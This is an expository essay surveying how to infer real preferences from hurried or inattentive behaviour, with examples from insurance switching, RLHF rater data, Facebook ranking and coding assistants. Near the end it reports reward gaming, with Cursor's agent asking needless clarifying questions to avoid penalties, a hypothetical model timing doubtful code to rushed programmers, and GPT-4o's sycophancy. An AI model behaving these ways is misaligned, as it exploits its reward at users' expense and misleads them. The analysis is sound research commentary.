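An invented example shows how to find an upper limit on the switching cost. Of 100 people in plan A, 40 move to plan B. The next year, B's premium rises by $300 relative to A's, and only 12 of the 40 (30%) stay in B. The switching cost made B less attractive in the first year but more attractive in the second, when the 40 would have to pay it to return to A. B's advantage over A therefore changed by twice the switching cost, minus $300. If the switching cost were more than $150, B would have become more attractive to everyone, whatever their lasting tastes, and at least 40% should have stayed.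 The 40 who moved probably liked B more than the others did, so even more of them should have stayed. Only 30% did, so the switching cost is below $150.

If few of the people who left a plan return after a large price cut, the switching cost must be above a certain amount. The Boston Medical Center plan raised its average premium from $701 to $1,171 in 2012 and cut it to $554 in 2013. Among its members who stayed in the scheme throughout, 16.9% left the plan in 2012, and fewer than a third of them came back in 2013, even though the plan was then cheaper than before the increase.

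| Model | Estimated switching cost per year | 99% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No unrestricted personal tastes | $987 to $1,527, depending on the version | Narrow for each version |
| Lasting tastes, with softmax choice | $591 | $432 to $754 |
| Lasting tastes, with few assumptions about randomness | $102 to $186 | $78 to $450 |

Allowing for lasting tastes reduced the estimated switching cost by at least 40%, and possibly by 90%. The two models that allow for lasting tastes give intervals that barely overlap, so the estimate still depends heavily on the assumed form of the randomness in people's choices. Pakes and colleagues assume that this randomness is unrelated from one year to the next. Their model therefore counts any persistence in choices that lasting tastes don't explain as switching cost, which makes their upper limit conservative.

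The cost also varied between people. In the poorer of two income groups, it was $292 to $377 for the healthier half and $75 to $154 for the sicker half. In the richer group, it was $432 to $528 for the healthier half and $120 to $216 for the sicker half. The model counts attachment to a doctor as taste, so these figures cover only the trouble of changing plans. Sick people may well be the most reluctant to switch overall, since they have doctors to lose.

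These results don't refute Handel's, because they concern different people and Handel's plans gave employees much less reason to prefer one for its own sake. But Handel's model would also have counted some lasting tastes as inertia, such as a belief that the most generous plan is always the safest. This objection applies less to the comparison with new employees than to the $2,032 figure, since new employees presumably held such beliefs about as often as everyone else.

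The size of the switching cost affects what a government should do. If people stay with a health plan because changing is a nuisance, reminders and simpler forms should help them. If they stay because they like the plan, pushing them to shop around may be a mistake, and encouraging a variety of plans may be better.

Pakes and colleagues also estimated what the Boston plan's market share would have been if it had charged the average of its 2012 and 2013 premiums in both years. With the higher switching costs, the models predicted a share about 4 percentage points larger in 2012 and almost unchanged in 2013. With a switching cost of $186, the models predicted a share 12 to 16 points larger in 2012 and 32 to 39 points smaller in 2013.

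This comparison exaggerates the difference, because it lowers the switching cost without putting lasting tastes in its place. At the premiums the plan actually charged, the same calculation predicts that its share would fall from 36% to between 3% and 5% in 2012. In fact, about five in six of its continuing members stayed. Pakes and colleagues describe the exercise only as an indication. But it does show that a learner can't correct an overestimated switching cost just by reducing it, because the learner must also account for the choices it wrongly attributed to that cost.

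### People who never looked

Someone who throws away the letter about next year's premiums keeps their plan without deciding whether they prefer it or whether switching is worth the trouble. Heiss, McFadden and colleagues (2019), in *Inattention and Switching Costs as Sources of Inertia in Medicare Part D*, tried to count such people among older Americans with prescription drug insurance. Members could choose from about 50 plans and change every autumn without a fee, but only about 10% switched. Those who did saved an average of $180 a year, based on the drugs they were already taking.

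Their model has two stages. In the first, a person either pays attention or stays in the current plan automatically. In the second, those who pay attention compare the plans, and they may still stay because they like their plan best or because switching is too much trouble.

Heiss and colleagues couldn't observe who was paying attention, so they used a difference in what people were told. Each autumn, members received a letter showing how their own plan would change, but they had to look up what other plans would charge. Suppose a rival plan becomes $100 cheaper than someone's own. The saving from switching is the same whether their own premium rose or the rival's fell, but the letter would show only a rise in their own. If more people switch after increases in their own premiums, that suggests the letter prompted them to look at other plans. People who switched had faced an average premium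 increase of $130, compared with $70 for people who stayed.

The estimated chance of paying attention in a given year averaged 32%. Ignoring inattention can therefore inflate the estimated switching cost. Suppose another plan is worth 1 more than a person's own on the softmax scale, and 10% of people switch. If everyone compared the plans, the switching cost would have to be 3.2 to produce that rate. If only 32% compared them, 31% of those people must have switched, which implies a cost of 1.8.

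Heiss and colleagues also allowed for differences in acuity, their term for the ability and willingness to choose carefully. People with more acuity were more likely to look at their options and chose better when they did. A model that ignored this would overestimate the benefit of making everyone look, because people who don't usually look would choose less well than those who do.

The weak point is the assumption that events which prompt people to look at plans don't also change what they want. One such event was reaching the gap in coverage, where members had to pay the full price of their drugs. This might prompt someone to look at plans, but it might also make them value gap coverage more. Heiss and colleagues report very similar results when they let past experience also affect acuity, which is somewhat reassuring.

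In their simulations, making people pay attention reduced inertia at least as much as removing switching costs. But people who developed a chronic condition that needed expensive drugs were no more likely to look at other plans, even though their old plan might no longer have suited them. An assistant could check the plans itself and tell the person only when a change seemed worthwhile. If the person then declined, that would be much better evidence of a preference than years of not switching.

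### Choices without a default

Forced choices, newcomers and price changes all give researchers the change of circumstances that the two-environment theorem requires, but each has a weakness. Newcomers are useful only if they want the same things as everyone else and already know what they want. Pakes and colleagues tried using people's first choices in the Massachusetts scheme as evidence of their lasting tastes. Taken alone, these data implied a switching cost of at least $600 with no upper limit, which conflicts with the paper's main result. They attributed this mostly to a lack of informative switches. Another possible explanation is that newcomers didn't yet know which plan would suit them. In the drug insurance data, people without a default, nearly all of them new, chose cheaper plans than people who kept their plan but more expensive ones than people who switched voluntarily.

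A forced choice avoids the problem of comparing different people. But the firm Handel studied sent repeated letters and emails to make sure that everyone chose, so employees may have thought harder that year than in later years. Forcing a choice also imposes the effort of choosing on everyone, including people who dislike it.

Researchers don't have to arrange price changes, but these changes are informative only about people who notice them and pay the new prices. The poorest members of the Massachusetts scheme paid nothing for any plan, so their choices could not show how many dollars a switch was worth to them.

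A subscription service could combine some of these advantages by removing the default for a small random group of customers at renewal and asking them to pick a plan from a short list. Random selection would make the group comparable with other customers, and most of its members would already know the service. If 90% of customers with the default kept their plan but only 60% of this group did, that would be good evidence that about a third of the customers who normally keep their plan do so because of the default.

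## Rating data and what a quick answer means

Companies that build language models pay people to compare pairs of answers. Neither answer is a default and picking either takes one click, so the effort of switching, which complicates insurance records, isn't a factor. The effort is in reading and judging the answers, and a rater can skip much of it without anyone noticing. The time a rater takes is an ambiguous clue, because people answer quickly both when they have a strong preference and when they aren't taking much care.

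### From two answers to a reward

Developers use these comparisons in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) describes in three stages. Developers first train the language model on example answers. Raters then choose between two answers to the same prompt, and developers use the choices to fit a reward model, which scores answers. Finally, developers train the language model to produce answers that score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour.

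The scores usually come from the softmax formula in the café example, which is called the Bradley–Terry model in this field. Most pairs get a single label, so the reward model's estimate of how strong a preference is has to be based on choices between other, similar answers.

Suppose answer A is long and correct, while answer B is short and has a mistake in its last paragraph. A rater who reads both to the end prefers A, but a rater who reads only the openings prefers B. The reward model learns from the second rater to favour answers like B. Some of that rater's dislike of reading is worth learning, since users have to read the answer too. But a rater on their two-hundredth comparison of the day may find reading much more of a burden than a user who wants to know the answer.

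People's ratings are also less stable than this training method assumes. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of answers twice, three days apart, and preferred the same answer in only 68% of 75 comparisons. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues found 44 cases in one dataset where a person's scores for the same answer to the same prompt differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One person scored a routine greeting at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another scored an answer that only repeated the prompt at 47 and at 1, which suggests careless reading on one of the two occasions.

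Ghafouri and colleagues attribute 25 of the 44 cases to people having no real preference and only 4 to faults in the measurement, such as careless reading. But a rater who wasn't trying would also score a greeting more or less at random, so the scores alone can't be used to distinguish a lack of preference from a lack of effort. Ghafouri and colleagues respond that raters who pass attention checks are inconsistent too. However, a check that catches someone who isn't reading at all may still miss someone who skims.

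Rating errors don't simply cancel out. In a second dataset, where people scored how harmful prompts were, the less consistent half of the raters gave scores 13 points lower on average, possibly because a person who answers at random will give clearly harmful prompts much lower scores than a careful person will. Removing highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

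### A model of choice and time

The drift-diffusion model, which psychologists use to explain how long decisions take, makes the ambiguity precise. While a rater compares two answers, evidence builds up. It moves towards the better answer at an average rate v, the strength of the preference, with random fluctuations of variance 1 per unit of time. The rater picks the better answer if the evidence reaches +a and the worse one if it reaches −a. A careful rater has a large a and waits for more evidence.

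Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, give the formulas for the chance of picking the better answer and the average time:

P(better) = 1 / [1 + exp(−2va)]

average time = (a/v) × tanh(va)

The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as va grows. If the better answer counts as +1 and the worse one as −1, the average choice is also tanh(va). The log-odds of the choice are therefore 2va. The average choice divided by the average time is v/a. Less caution lowers the log-odds but raises this ratio.

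Suppose two raters have the same preference, v = 1, but one is careful (a = 1) and the other is in a hurry (a = 0.5).

| | Careful rater | Hurried rater |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the better answer | 88% | 73% |
| Average time | 0.76 | 0.23 |
| Log-odds (2va) | 2 | 1 |
| Average choice ÷ average time (v/a) | 1 | 2 |
| v from choices, assuming a = 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| v from the ratio, assuming a = 1 | 1 | 2 |
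| v from both together | 1 | 1 |

If a learner assumes everyone is careful, its estimate of the hurried rater's preference strength will be half the true value when based on the choices and twice the true value when based on the ratio. Using the choices and the ratio together removes the error. For the hurried rater, half the log-odds gives va = 0.5 and the ratio gives v/a = 2. Multiplying them gives v² = 1, so v = 1, and dividing the first by the second gives a² = 0.25, so a = 0.5.

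Average response time alone can't distinguish a hurried rater from a careful one with a very strong preference. A careful rater with v = 4.3 would also take 0.23 units on average, but would almost never pick the worse answer. A single fast choice could have come from either rater, so a learner needs many choices between the same or similar answers to estimate how often the rater makes mistakes.

The calculation also depends on measuring only decision time. If each rater spends 1 extra unit of time reading before any evidence builds up, and the learner counts it as decision time, the recovered v falls to 0.66 for the careful rater and 0.43 for the hurried one. This is a bigger problem for text than for pictures, because reading time varies with an answer's length and difficulty.

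Hurry may change v as well as a, as in the example of the two flats, where someone in a hurry compared only the rents. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) describes an experiment by Flanagan and colleagues (2023) in which people judged whether someone had broken a rule. Those who had to wait 15 seconds before answering relied more on the wording of the rule than those who had to answer within 4 seconds, so the two groups partly used different standards. In such cases, choices and response times together recover the preference a rater had in a hurry, not the one they would have had with more time.

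### How people interpret hesitation

People draw similar conclusions from how long others take to choose. *A rational model of people's inferences about others' preferences based on response times* (Gates, Callaway and colleagues, 2021) combines the drift-diffusion model with Bayes' rule to predict what an observer should conclude from a choice and the time it took. As the model predicted, people thought that someone who decided faster liked the chosen item more. They also used earlier choices and response times to predict new choices. For example, if a friend instantly picks soup over salad but hesitates before picking soup over pasta, the friend would probably pick pasta over salad.

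The participants could also consider whether the person deciding was being cautious or careless. Like the children who knew that a tall box made Ernie tired, they had independent information about the cause of the behaviour. Rating logs rarely contain such information.

### Learning from simulated times

Response times are most useful when preferences are strong. With a = 1, a rater picks the better answer 99.8% of the time if v is 3 and 99.97% of the time if v is 4, so a learner would need thousands of choices to tell the two apart. The average response times, 0.33 and 0.25, are much easier to distinguish. Sawarni and colleagues prove that the error in the learned reward can grow exponentially with preference strength when the learner uses only choices, but grows far more slowly when it also uses response times.

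Their method also reduces the effect of errors in the estimated average time. Suppose v is 1 and the learner's estimate of the average decision time is 10% too high. Dividing the average choice by this estimate gives a v of 0.91. Sawarni and colleagues instead start with a rough estimate of v and use it to correct for the gap between each observed time and the expected one. If the rough estimate is 10% too low, the corrected v is 0.99. The remaining error is roughly the product of the two original errors, so it is small when both are small.

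In tests, the method did better than learning from choices alone on simple rewards, more complicated ones and a collection of about 500,000 computer-generated images. But the researchers simulated every choice and response time with the drift-diffusion model, including those for the images, so the tests could not show whether the model fits real people.

The main version of the method assumes that the boundary a is known and equal to 1. If a is unknown, the method learns v/a, which Sawarni and colleagues consider sufficient for training. In simulations with boundaries from 0.5 to 2.5, this version had a mean squared error of 9 to 10, compared with 13 to 20 for learning from choices alone. An unknown a, like a wrong softmax temperature, doesn't change the ranking of preferences unless a varies. If careful raters compare answers about programming, and hurried raters with half their a compare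 answers about medicine, equally strong preferences will look twice as strong for medicine.

*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) uses response times to adapt a reward model to new kinds of raters, and it fixes the boundaries at ±0.5. With those boundaries, the careful rater in the table, whose ratio is 1, would get a v of 0.5 instead of 1.

### Times from real raters

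*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) relies on the weaker assumption that faster choices reflect stronger preferences within a group of similar comparisons, such as those by one rater. The method sorts each group from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to give larger score differences to the faster choices. It ignores how much faster they were, so doubling a rater's speed on every comparison would not change that rater's ranking. In simulations, it needed 61% to 83% as much data to match a model trained on choices alone.

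Kaufmann and colleagues then tested their method on MultiPref, a dataset of real ratings by 227 people that, unusually, includes how long each rating took. They grouped the ratings by rater and text length. They also tried other ways of ordering the comparisons, and scored the resulting reward models on RewardBench 2, a separate test.

| Order of the comparisons | RewardBench 2 score |
|---|---|
| None (choices only) | 52.6% |
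| Random | 47.7% |
| Response time | 47.2% |
| Strength of preference stated by the rater | 53.2% |
| Agreement among four raters | 55.6% |

Real response times were no more useful than a random order, and both did worse than ignoring strength. On held-out ratings from MultiPref itself, using response times beat using choices alone by 1.5 percentage points, but the random order did almost as well.

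The recorded times may be part of the problem, because they included answering further questions and writing justifications. Within a typical rater's work, time had a correlation of 0.47 with the length of the text but only −0.08 with agreement among raters, the best available proxy for preference strength. When Kaufmann and colleagues also controlled for length, the correlation with agreement shrank to −0.05. They suggest that consistently fast raters may also have given poorer ratings, which a learner would wrongly treat as strong preferences if it compared times across raters.

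Comparing times within a rater removes that problem but not the effect of fatigue. If a rater's boundary falls from 1 in the morning to 0.5 in the evening, an evening choice with v = 1 takes 0.23 units on average, and a morning choice with v = 2 takes 0.48. Because the evening choice is faster, the method would rank the weaker preference as stronger. Kaufmann and colleagues mention the option of also grouping by session, which would help if the rater's caution stayed roughly constant within each session.

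Agreement among raters worked best, but measuring it requires several people to judge each pair. It would also mislead a learner if the raters agreed because they all took the same shortcut, such as choosing whichever answer was easier to read.

### People with different preferences

Response times have worked better in a simpler setting, choices between a small reward today and a larger one later. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (Echenique, Fallah and Jordan, 2025) bases its method on the ratio of average choice to average time. If z is a choice (+1 or −1) and t is the time it took, this ratio is the value of x that minimizes the average of tx²/2 − zx. The method therefore doesn't require knowing how times are distributed. It also works for some models in which evidence accumulates separately for each option and the option whose evidence accumulates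 fastest is chosen.

Echenique and colleagues fitted the drift-diffusion version to 100 choices by each person and used it to predict another 40, with an average error rate of 6%. Including response times improved the predictions and gave higher estimates of patience than choices alone did. They find the higher estimates more credible because the predictions were better, but better predictions are weak evidence about values, as the learners in the road-crossing game showed. Fitting each person separately does at least prevent differences in caution between people from distorting the result.

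That option is not available when raters are anonymous or give only a few answers each. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) addresses this case. Suppose three quarters of raters slightly prefer answer A (v = 0.5) and a quarter strongly prefer answer B (v = 2 in B's favour), all with a = 1. A wins 55% of the choices, although the average preference favours B by 0.125. The response times contain the missing information, because raters who strongly prefer B take 0.48 units on average and the others take 0.92. The method weights each choice by a function of its response time, which gives the correct average preference even if every rater makes only one choice.

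The weights depend on a, the distance to the boundary, which the method estimates mainly from the fastest answers. Even when a preference is strong, the evidence rarely reaches a distant boundary almost at once, so the number of extremely fast answers depends mostly on how close the boundary is. Extremely fast answers are also the most likely to be careless clicks.

The researchers used 13,793 money choices by 98 people to compare the direction of the estimated average preference with the average of separate estimates for each person. On their similarity measure, where 1 is a perfect match, the new method reached about 0.998, while the method using choices alone levelled off at 0.993 to 0.994. The gain is consistent but small, and the task did not involve reading two long answers.

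The method also assumes that all raters share one boundary. If half of them were careful, with a = 1, and the other half were hurried, with a = 0.5, the estimated boundary would approach 0.5 with more data, because nearly all the fastest answers would come from the hurried half. The method would then treat the careful raters as hurried too. Echenique and colleagues acknowledge that caution may vary between raters or over time. They discuss possible adjustments but leave a full treatment to later work.

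### Do raters get tired?

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk explain why fatigue might do more than make labels more random, an effect that would be easy to ignore on its own. Suppose rested raters prefer a thorough answer 70% of the time and tired raters prefer it 40% of the time. If tired raters supply half the labels, the pooled labels favor the thorough answer in 55% of comparisons, and its apparent advantage in log-odds falls from 0.85 to 0.20. Collecting more labels under the same conditions would only make the 55% estimate more precise.

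Those percentages are invented. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have no real ones, since their paper proposes an audit and a pilot study but reports no measurements of raters. They also focus more on distress, for example among people who have to read harmful material, than on ordinary tiredness. They point out that the datasets available to researchers usually lack records of breaks, workload and time spent on the task, so an outsider can't check who was tired when.

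Some direct evidence comes from a different kind of labelling. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026), three students labelled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a southern African language, with the main work split into seven batches of 500. Their agreement fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. They also gave the same label in longer runs, which averaged about 1.4 or 1.5 labels in the training batch and between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last two batches. The rise was clear for two of the three students.

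Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret the longer runs as a sign of labelling on autopilot. But run length also depends on how common each label is. If labels came in random order, in the same proportions as in the finished dataset, the average run would be about 1.6 labels. If the share of positive tweets fell from 15% to about 5%, the average would rise to 1.8 even if the students were just as attentive. Comparing each student's runs with those in a shuffled version of their labels for the same batch would separate the two explanations.

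The timing doesn't fit a simple fall in caution either. In the drift-diffusion model, a lower boundary makes people faster and less accurate at the same time. The students' typical time between labels fell from about 20 seconds to under 9, but the biggest drop came between the first two batches, when agreement hardly changed. Agreement fell most between the fourth and fifth batches, after the students had stopped getting faster. The fifth batch coincided with tests and assignment deadlines, so they may have been distracted rather than tired of the task.

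The evidence for preference ratings is weaker. *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025) reports that quality fell less over long sessions with its new rating format than with a standard one. Only five raters used each format, so the result could simply reflect differences in stamina between the groups.

### Deadlines assigned at random

None of these studies of rating data assigned time pressure to raters at random. Raters choose their own pace, so a fast rating may come from an easy pair, a strong preference, a skilled reader or a rater who wants to finish. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) comes close, since it gave some participants a visible timer and others none. But its participants were answering questions with an AI's advice, not judging which of two answers they preferred.

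A similar experiment with raters could test whether hurry changes only their caution. Each rater would judge some pairs with a short deadline and similar pairs without one, and the software would record reading time and deciding time separately. If hurry only lowers the boundary, the v recovered from choices and times should be the same in both conditions. If most raters prefer the thorough answer without the deadline but the short one with it, the deadline has changed what they are judging.

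## Deployed systems that learn from hurried behaviour

In *Automating Automaticity*, Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned time pressure to people choosing films. They then trained recommendation algorithms on the choices and looked for a similar pattern on Facebook. This matters commercially because most recommender systems learn from quick behaviour, such as what people tap while scrolling.

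The researchers studied the error of favouring one's own group. Psychologists have found that people do this more when they act automatically than when they deliberate. An algorithm that learns from automatic choices should therefore favour a user's own group more than the user would on reflection.

### Choosing films against the clock

In the first experiment, 981 people in the United States each picked four films from a list of 42. Every film came with a real review, to which the researchers attached a random name suggesting the reviewer's race and gender. Some participants had 5 minutes, were warned that this was not much time, and saw a clock that counted in milliseconds. The rest had 15 minutes, were told this was plenty, and saw a slower clock. Because the names were random, the films themselves could not explain a preference for reviewers of the participant's own race or gender.

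The researchers then trained one algorithm on the hurried choices and another on the unhurried ones. Each used details such as a person's favourite genre and the reviewer's apparent race to rank the films for people whose choices were not in its training data. A second experiment repeated this with 753 white men.

| Experiment | Time | Extra chance of choosing a film from an own-group reviewer | Extra places the algorithm gave such films |
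|---|---|---|---|
| First | 15 minutes | 0.9 points | 1.0 |
| First | 5 minutes | 3.0 points | 2.7 |
| Second | 15 minutes | 0.8 points | 1.9 |
| Second | 5 minutes | 0.5 points | 3.3 |

In the first experiment, hurry increased the preference for own-group reviewers by 2.1 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.0, so the effect is barely statistically significant. In the second, hurry made no detectable difference to people's choices, yet the algorithm trained on hurried choices favoured own-group reviewers more than the one trained on unhurried choices.

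Agan and colleagues explain that an algorithm averages over similar people and films, which removes much of the randomness in individual choices and makes small tendencies easier to detect. Ranking also magnifies these tendencies, since a film with a 13.1% chance of being chosen goes above every film with a 13.0% chance. But averaging cannot separate a lasting tendency from a coincidence in the training data. The researchers trained only one algorithm per condition, so a coincidence in its data would have affected all of that algorithm's rankings. The second experiment shows that an algorithm can turn a tiny difference in choices into a consistent difference in rankings, but it is weak evidence that hurry caused the difference.

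Five minutes may also have been too long to make people feel rushed. Agan (2025) registered a follow-up under the same title with 3,200 white men that would give some of the hurried participants only 1 minute. The registration, last updated in July 2025, lists no results.

A third experiment showed how the error can reinforce itself. It gave all 757 participants 5 minutes and compared choices from a randomly ordered list of films with choices from a list ordered by the ranking learned from the second experiment's hurried choices. That ranking put own-group reviewers' films 8.3 places higher, about the same boost it gave a person's favourite genre. It increased people's tendency to choose those films by 3.5 points (standard error 1.2), presumably because people start at the top of a list. A company that trained its next algorithm on these choices would be training it partly on the effects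 of the previous one.

### Two rankings on Facebook

Agan and colleagues then compared two of Facebook's rankings. News Feed orders posts, mostly from people the user already knows, and users react to them quickly. People You May Know suggests new friends, and users think harder before adding one. In a survey of 300 people, users reported deliberating more over friend suggestions than over posts on all nine measures, by an average of 0.22 standard deviations.

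For the American audit, 662 Facebook users shared their screens with an interviewer in 2020. They went through the first 60 posts in their News Feed and rated those posted by people on a scale from 1 ("can skip") to 7 ("definitely want to see"). The interviewer recorded each poster's apparent race. Of these users, 436 also went through 60 friend suggestions. When the researchers asked 50 participants to guess what the study was about, none mentioned race.

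Among posts that users wanted to see equally, News Feed ranked those by people of the user's own race (own-group posts) 1.19 places higher than out-group posts (standard error 0.21). Users rated own-group and out-group posts about equally. In People You May Know, own-group suggestions ranked 0.24 places lower (standard error 0.22), which is not statistically distinguishable from no difference.

A post ranked 1.69 places higher when the user's desire to see it was one standard deviation stronger, so having a poster of the user's race had the same effect on rank as an increase of about 0.7 standard deviations in that desire. The absolute effect of shared race was modest, raising a post's chance of appearing in the first ten by 2.2 percentage points, from about 17%.

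The researchers repeated the audit with 200 people in India, using names to identify Hindus and Muslims. News Feed placed posts by people of the user's own religion 1.11 places higher (standard error 0.40). The difference in friend suggestions was about a fifth of a place, but with this smaller sample the researchers could not rule out a bias of 0.8 places.

Hurry is one possible reason for the contrast between the two products, but they differ in other ways:

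- News Feed ranks posts by people whom the user mostly knows, and its algorithm can learn from a long history with each of them. People You May Know ranks people with whom the user may have no history.
- The researchers adjusted for different things. They asked how much users wanted to see a post, but only how familiar a suggested friend was, which is not the same as wanting that person as a friend.
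- Own-group suggestions had fewer friends in common with the user, 21.9 on average compared with 24.4. If Facebook ranks people partly by mutual friends, this could have hidden a bias in favour of the user's own group.
- The audit compared people within the first 60 suggestions, so it could not detect a bias in who reached the list.

Family ties are a less likely explanation, because the News Feed result also held for posts by people outside the family. But there is little direct evidence that users' quick reactions were biased. Among about 100 participants, 59.9% of recent reactions and comments were on own-group posts. Agan and colleagues contrast this with the posts users most wanted to see, 44.7% of which were own-group posts. However, own-group members wrote 60.1% of the personal posts in the audit, so the reactions may partly reflect who was posting.

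The audits show a gap between News Feed's ranking and what users said they wanted. The laboratory experiments make hurry a plausible cause, but only Facebook could test this directly, for example by training the same ranking system once on quick reactions and once on slower ones.

### The inversion problem

Kleinberg and colleagues use the Facebook audit as an example of what they call an inversion problem. A system predicts behaviour, but its designers want to know something about the person's mind, so they have to work backwards from the behaviour. The paper compares this to sonar, which records how long a sound takes to return. A submarine's crew can convert that time into a distance only because physicists know how sound travels through water. Data about behaviour look easier to interpret, so designers often skip the inversion.

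Their main example is an imaginary smart pantry that orders whatever its owner eats. The owner can't resist Doritos, so they keep only a few small bags at home. The pantry detects how fast these disappear and orders larger bags, then more of them. It accurately predicts what the owner will eat, but the owner ends up eating far more Doritos than they want to.

Kleinberg and colleagues cite evidence that radiologists' errors may be as much as 25% more common at the end of a shift. They know of no algorithm for automating medical judgements that allows for this, and developers typically don't record how long the radiologist had been working. As with paid raters, developers can't correct for fatigue afterwards without that record.

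One remedy is to compare behaviours that take different amounts of thought. Suppose a survey scores the automaticity of tapping on a post at 3 and of commenting at 2, and people favour their own group by 0.6 in log-odds when they tap and by 0.4 when they comment. If the bias is proportional to automaticity, it would vanish in a fully considered choice. But it might instead level off at 0.4, however long people thought. Both patterns fit the two measurements, so the designer needs a theory of how automaticity affects choice, as Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge.

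Another remedy is to ask a small sample of users what they want and learn where their answers differ from their clicks. A designer might find that 50-year-olds regret eating Doritos and that teenage athletes don't, then apply this to millions of pantry owners who never answered a survey.

Both remedies assume that the more deliberate choice is closer to what the person really wants, which may not hold. When people deliberate, they may give the answer that makes them look good. They may also choose worse, since quick judgements can be better in situations where someone has had plenty of practice. An experienced programmer, for example, may be right to approve a routine command at a glance.

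Agan and colleagues doubt that participants adjusted their ratings to look unbiased, because participants didn't know the study was about race and, to hide a bias, would have had to keep track of their ratings for each group across dozens of posts. They also argue that such dishonesty should have affected both products, but this is less convincing because people have little reason to lie about how familiar someone is.

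Both papers concede the deeper objection that nobody can measure a person's true preferences, and they use "preferences" to mean what people would choose with more thought. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that an imperfect correction can still help. Search engines improved once their designers allowed for people's habit of clicking the top result, even though nobody fully understood what searchers wanted. Similarly, just treating the Doritos as ambiguous evidence of what the pantry's owner wants would help the owner.

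This reply is a good reason to stop treating every click as a preference, but it doesn't settle whether quick or considered choices should take priority when they conflict. Armstrong and Mindermann's result implies that more behavioural data won't settle it either. A designer could let users decide, for example by offering a feed based on their ratings alongside one based on their clicks.

### Approving commands and rejecting plans

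Coding assistants now produce a lot of data of this kind. An assistant may ask permission before running a command, or present a plan for approval before starting a larger task. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding assistant approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans. These are Anthropic's own figures about a product it sells.

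A naive learner would conclude from the 97% that users are happy with nearly every command, but the figure has at least three other possible explanations. Most commands may be harmless, so careful users would approve them too. Reading each command may take more effort than it seems worth. Or users may want fewer checks and be willing to accept the risk.

The approval rate alone is not enough to distinguish these explanations. A 97% approval rate could mean that users read every prompt and object to 3% of commands. It could also mean that they would object to 30% but read only one prompt in ten and approve the rest unread.

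Users' rejections of plans show that they don't simply approve whatever appears on the screen. But plans come up less often than commands and can determine hours of work, so they are worth more attention. Users may also reject a plan to ask for a change to one step. The gap between 3% and 39% therefore doesn't measure how much less carefully people read commands.

To tell whether users approve commands out of preference or to save effort, a designer could test whether they refuse more commands when reading them takes almost no effort. The designer could randomly give some users a one-line explanation of what each command would do, then later ask both groups to review a sample of the commands they had approved, at a time when they have no work waiting.

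| Explanation | Refusals with the one-line explanation | Later review of approved commands |
|---|---|---|
| Most commands are harmless | Stay near 3% | Users object to very few |
| Reading costs too much | Rise | Users without the explanation object to more |
| Users want fewer checks | Stay near 3% | Users see risks but would still rather not be asked |

If the commands are harmless, the assistant can stop asking about that kind of command. If they take too much effort to read, it should keep the check and make it easier to read. If users understand the risks and still don't want to be asked, the 97% reflects a preference, though an employer may have reasons to overrule it.

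### Learning from clicks and edits

Some companies already use such clicks directly as a reward. Cursor, a code editor, suggests changes that a programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of its reward, with 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

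0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore learns to show a suggestion only when p is above 25%. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, users accepted roughly as many suggestions as before and had fewer unwanted ones to dismiss.

That saves users effort, but the reward does not depend on how carefully they read the suggestion. Suppose a programmer would accept a doubtful suggestion 15% of the time when calm and 35% when rushing. The expected reward for showing it is then −0.10 when the programmer is calm and 0.10 when the programmer is rushing. If the model can detect signs of rushing, it will learn to offer doubtful code when the programmer is least likely to check it.

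Some evidence links frequent acceptance with inattention. Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *To Tab or Not to Tab*, gave 55 programming students a tool that occasionally suggested an unsuitable line, such as one that made a counter go down instead of up. Students who accepted more suggestions with the Tab key also tended to accept more of these planted lines (a correlation of 0.73). Part of this is arithmetic, since someone who accepts everything will accept the planted lines too. Students who looked at suggestions for longer tended to accept fewer planted lines (a correlation of −0.26), but the researchers did not assign viewing times, so the relationship may not be causal.

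GitHub's *The road to better completions* describes a related problem with its Copilot assistant. Focusing heavily on acceptance could favour many short, simple suggestions, so the company began to count the characters that users accept and keep. Keeping code is better evidence of what the programmer wants than accepting it, because they have had time to change their mind, although code also survives when nobody reads it again.

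*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor retrains its coding agent on users' responses, releasing new versions as often as every five hours. In a comparison test with real users, 2.28% more of the agent's edits stayed in the code, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. But the agent received no penalty for code it didn't write, so it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, until the engineers noticed and changed the reward. Answering questions takes users effort, so a reward meant to serve them should count that effort too.

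A quick rating can also mislead a system about what is good for people. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulses. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the training added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which probably contributed to the problem. The company began withdrawing the update three days after releasing it. The update combined several changes, so the episode doesn't show how much the clicks contributed, or whether more considered ratings would have been better.

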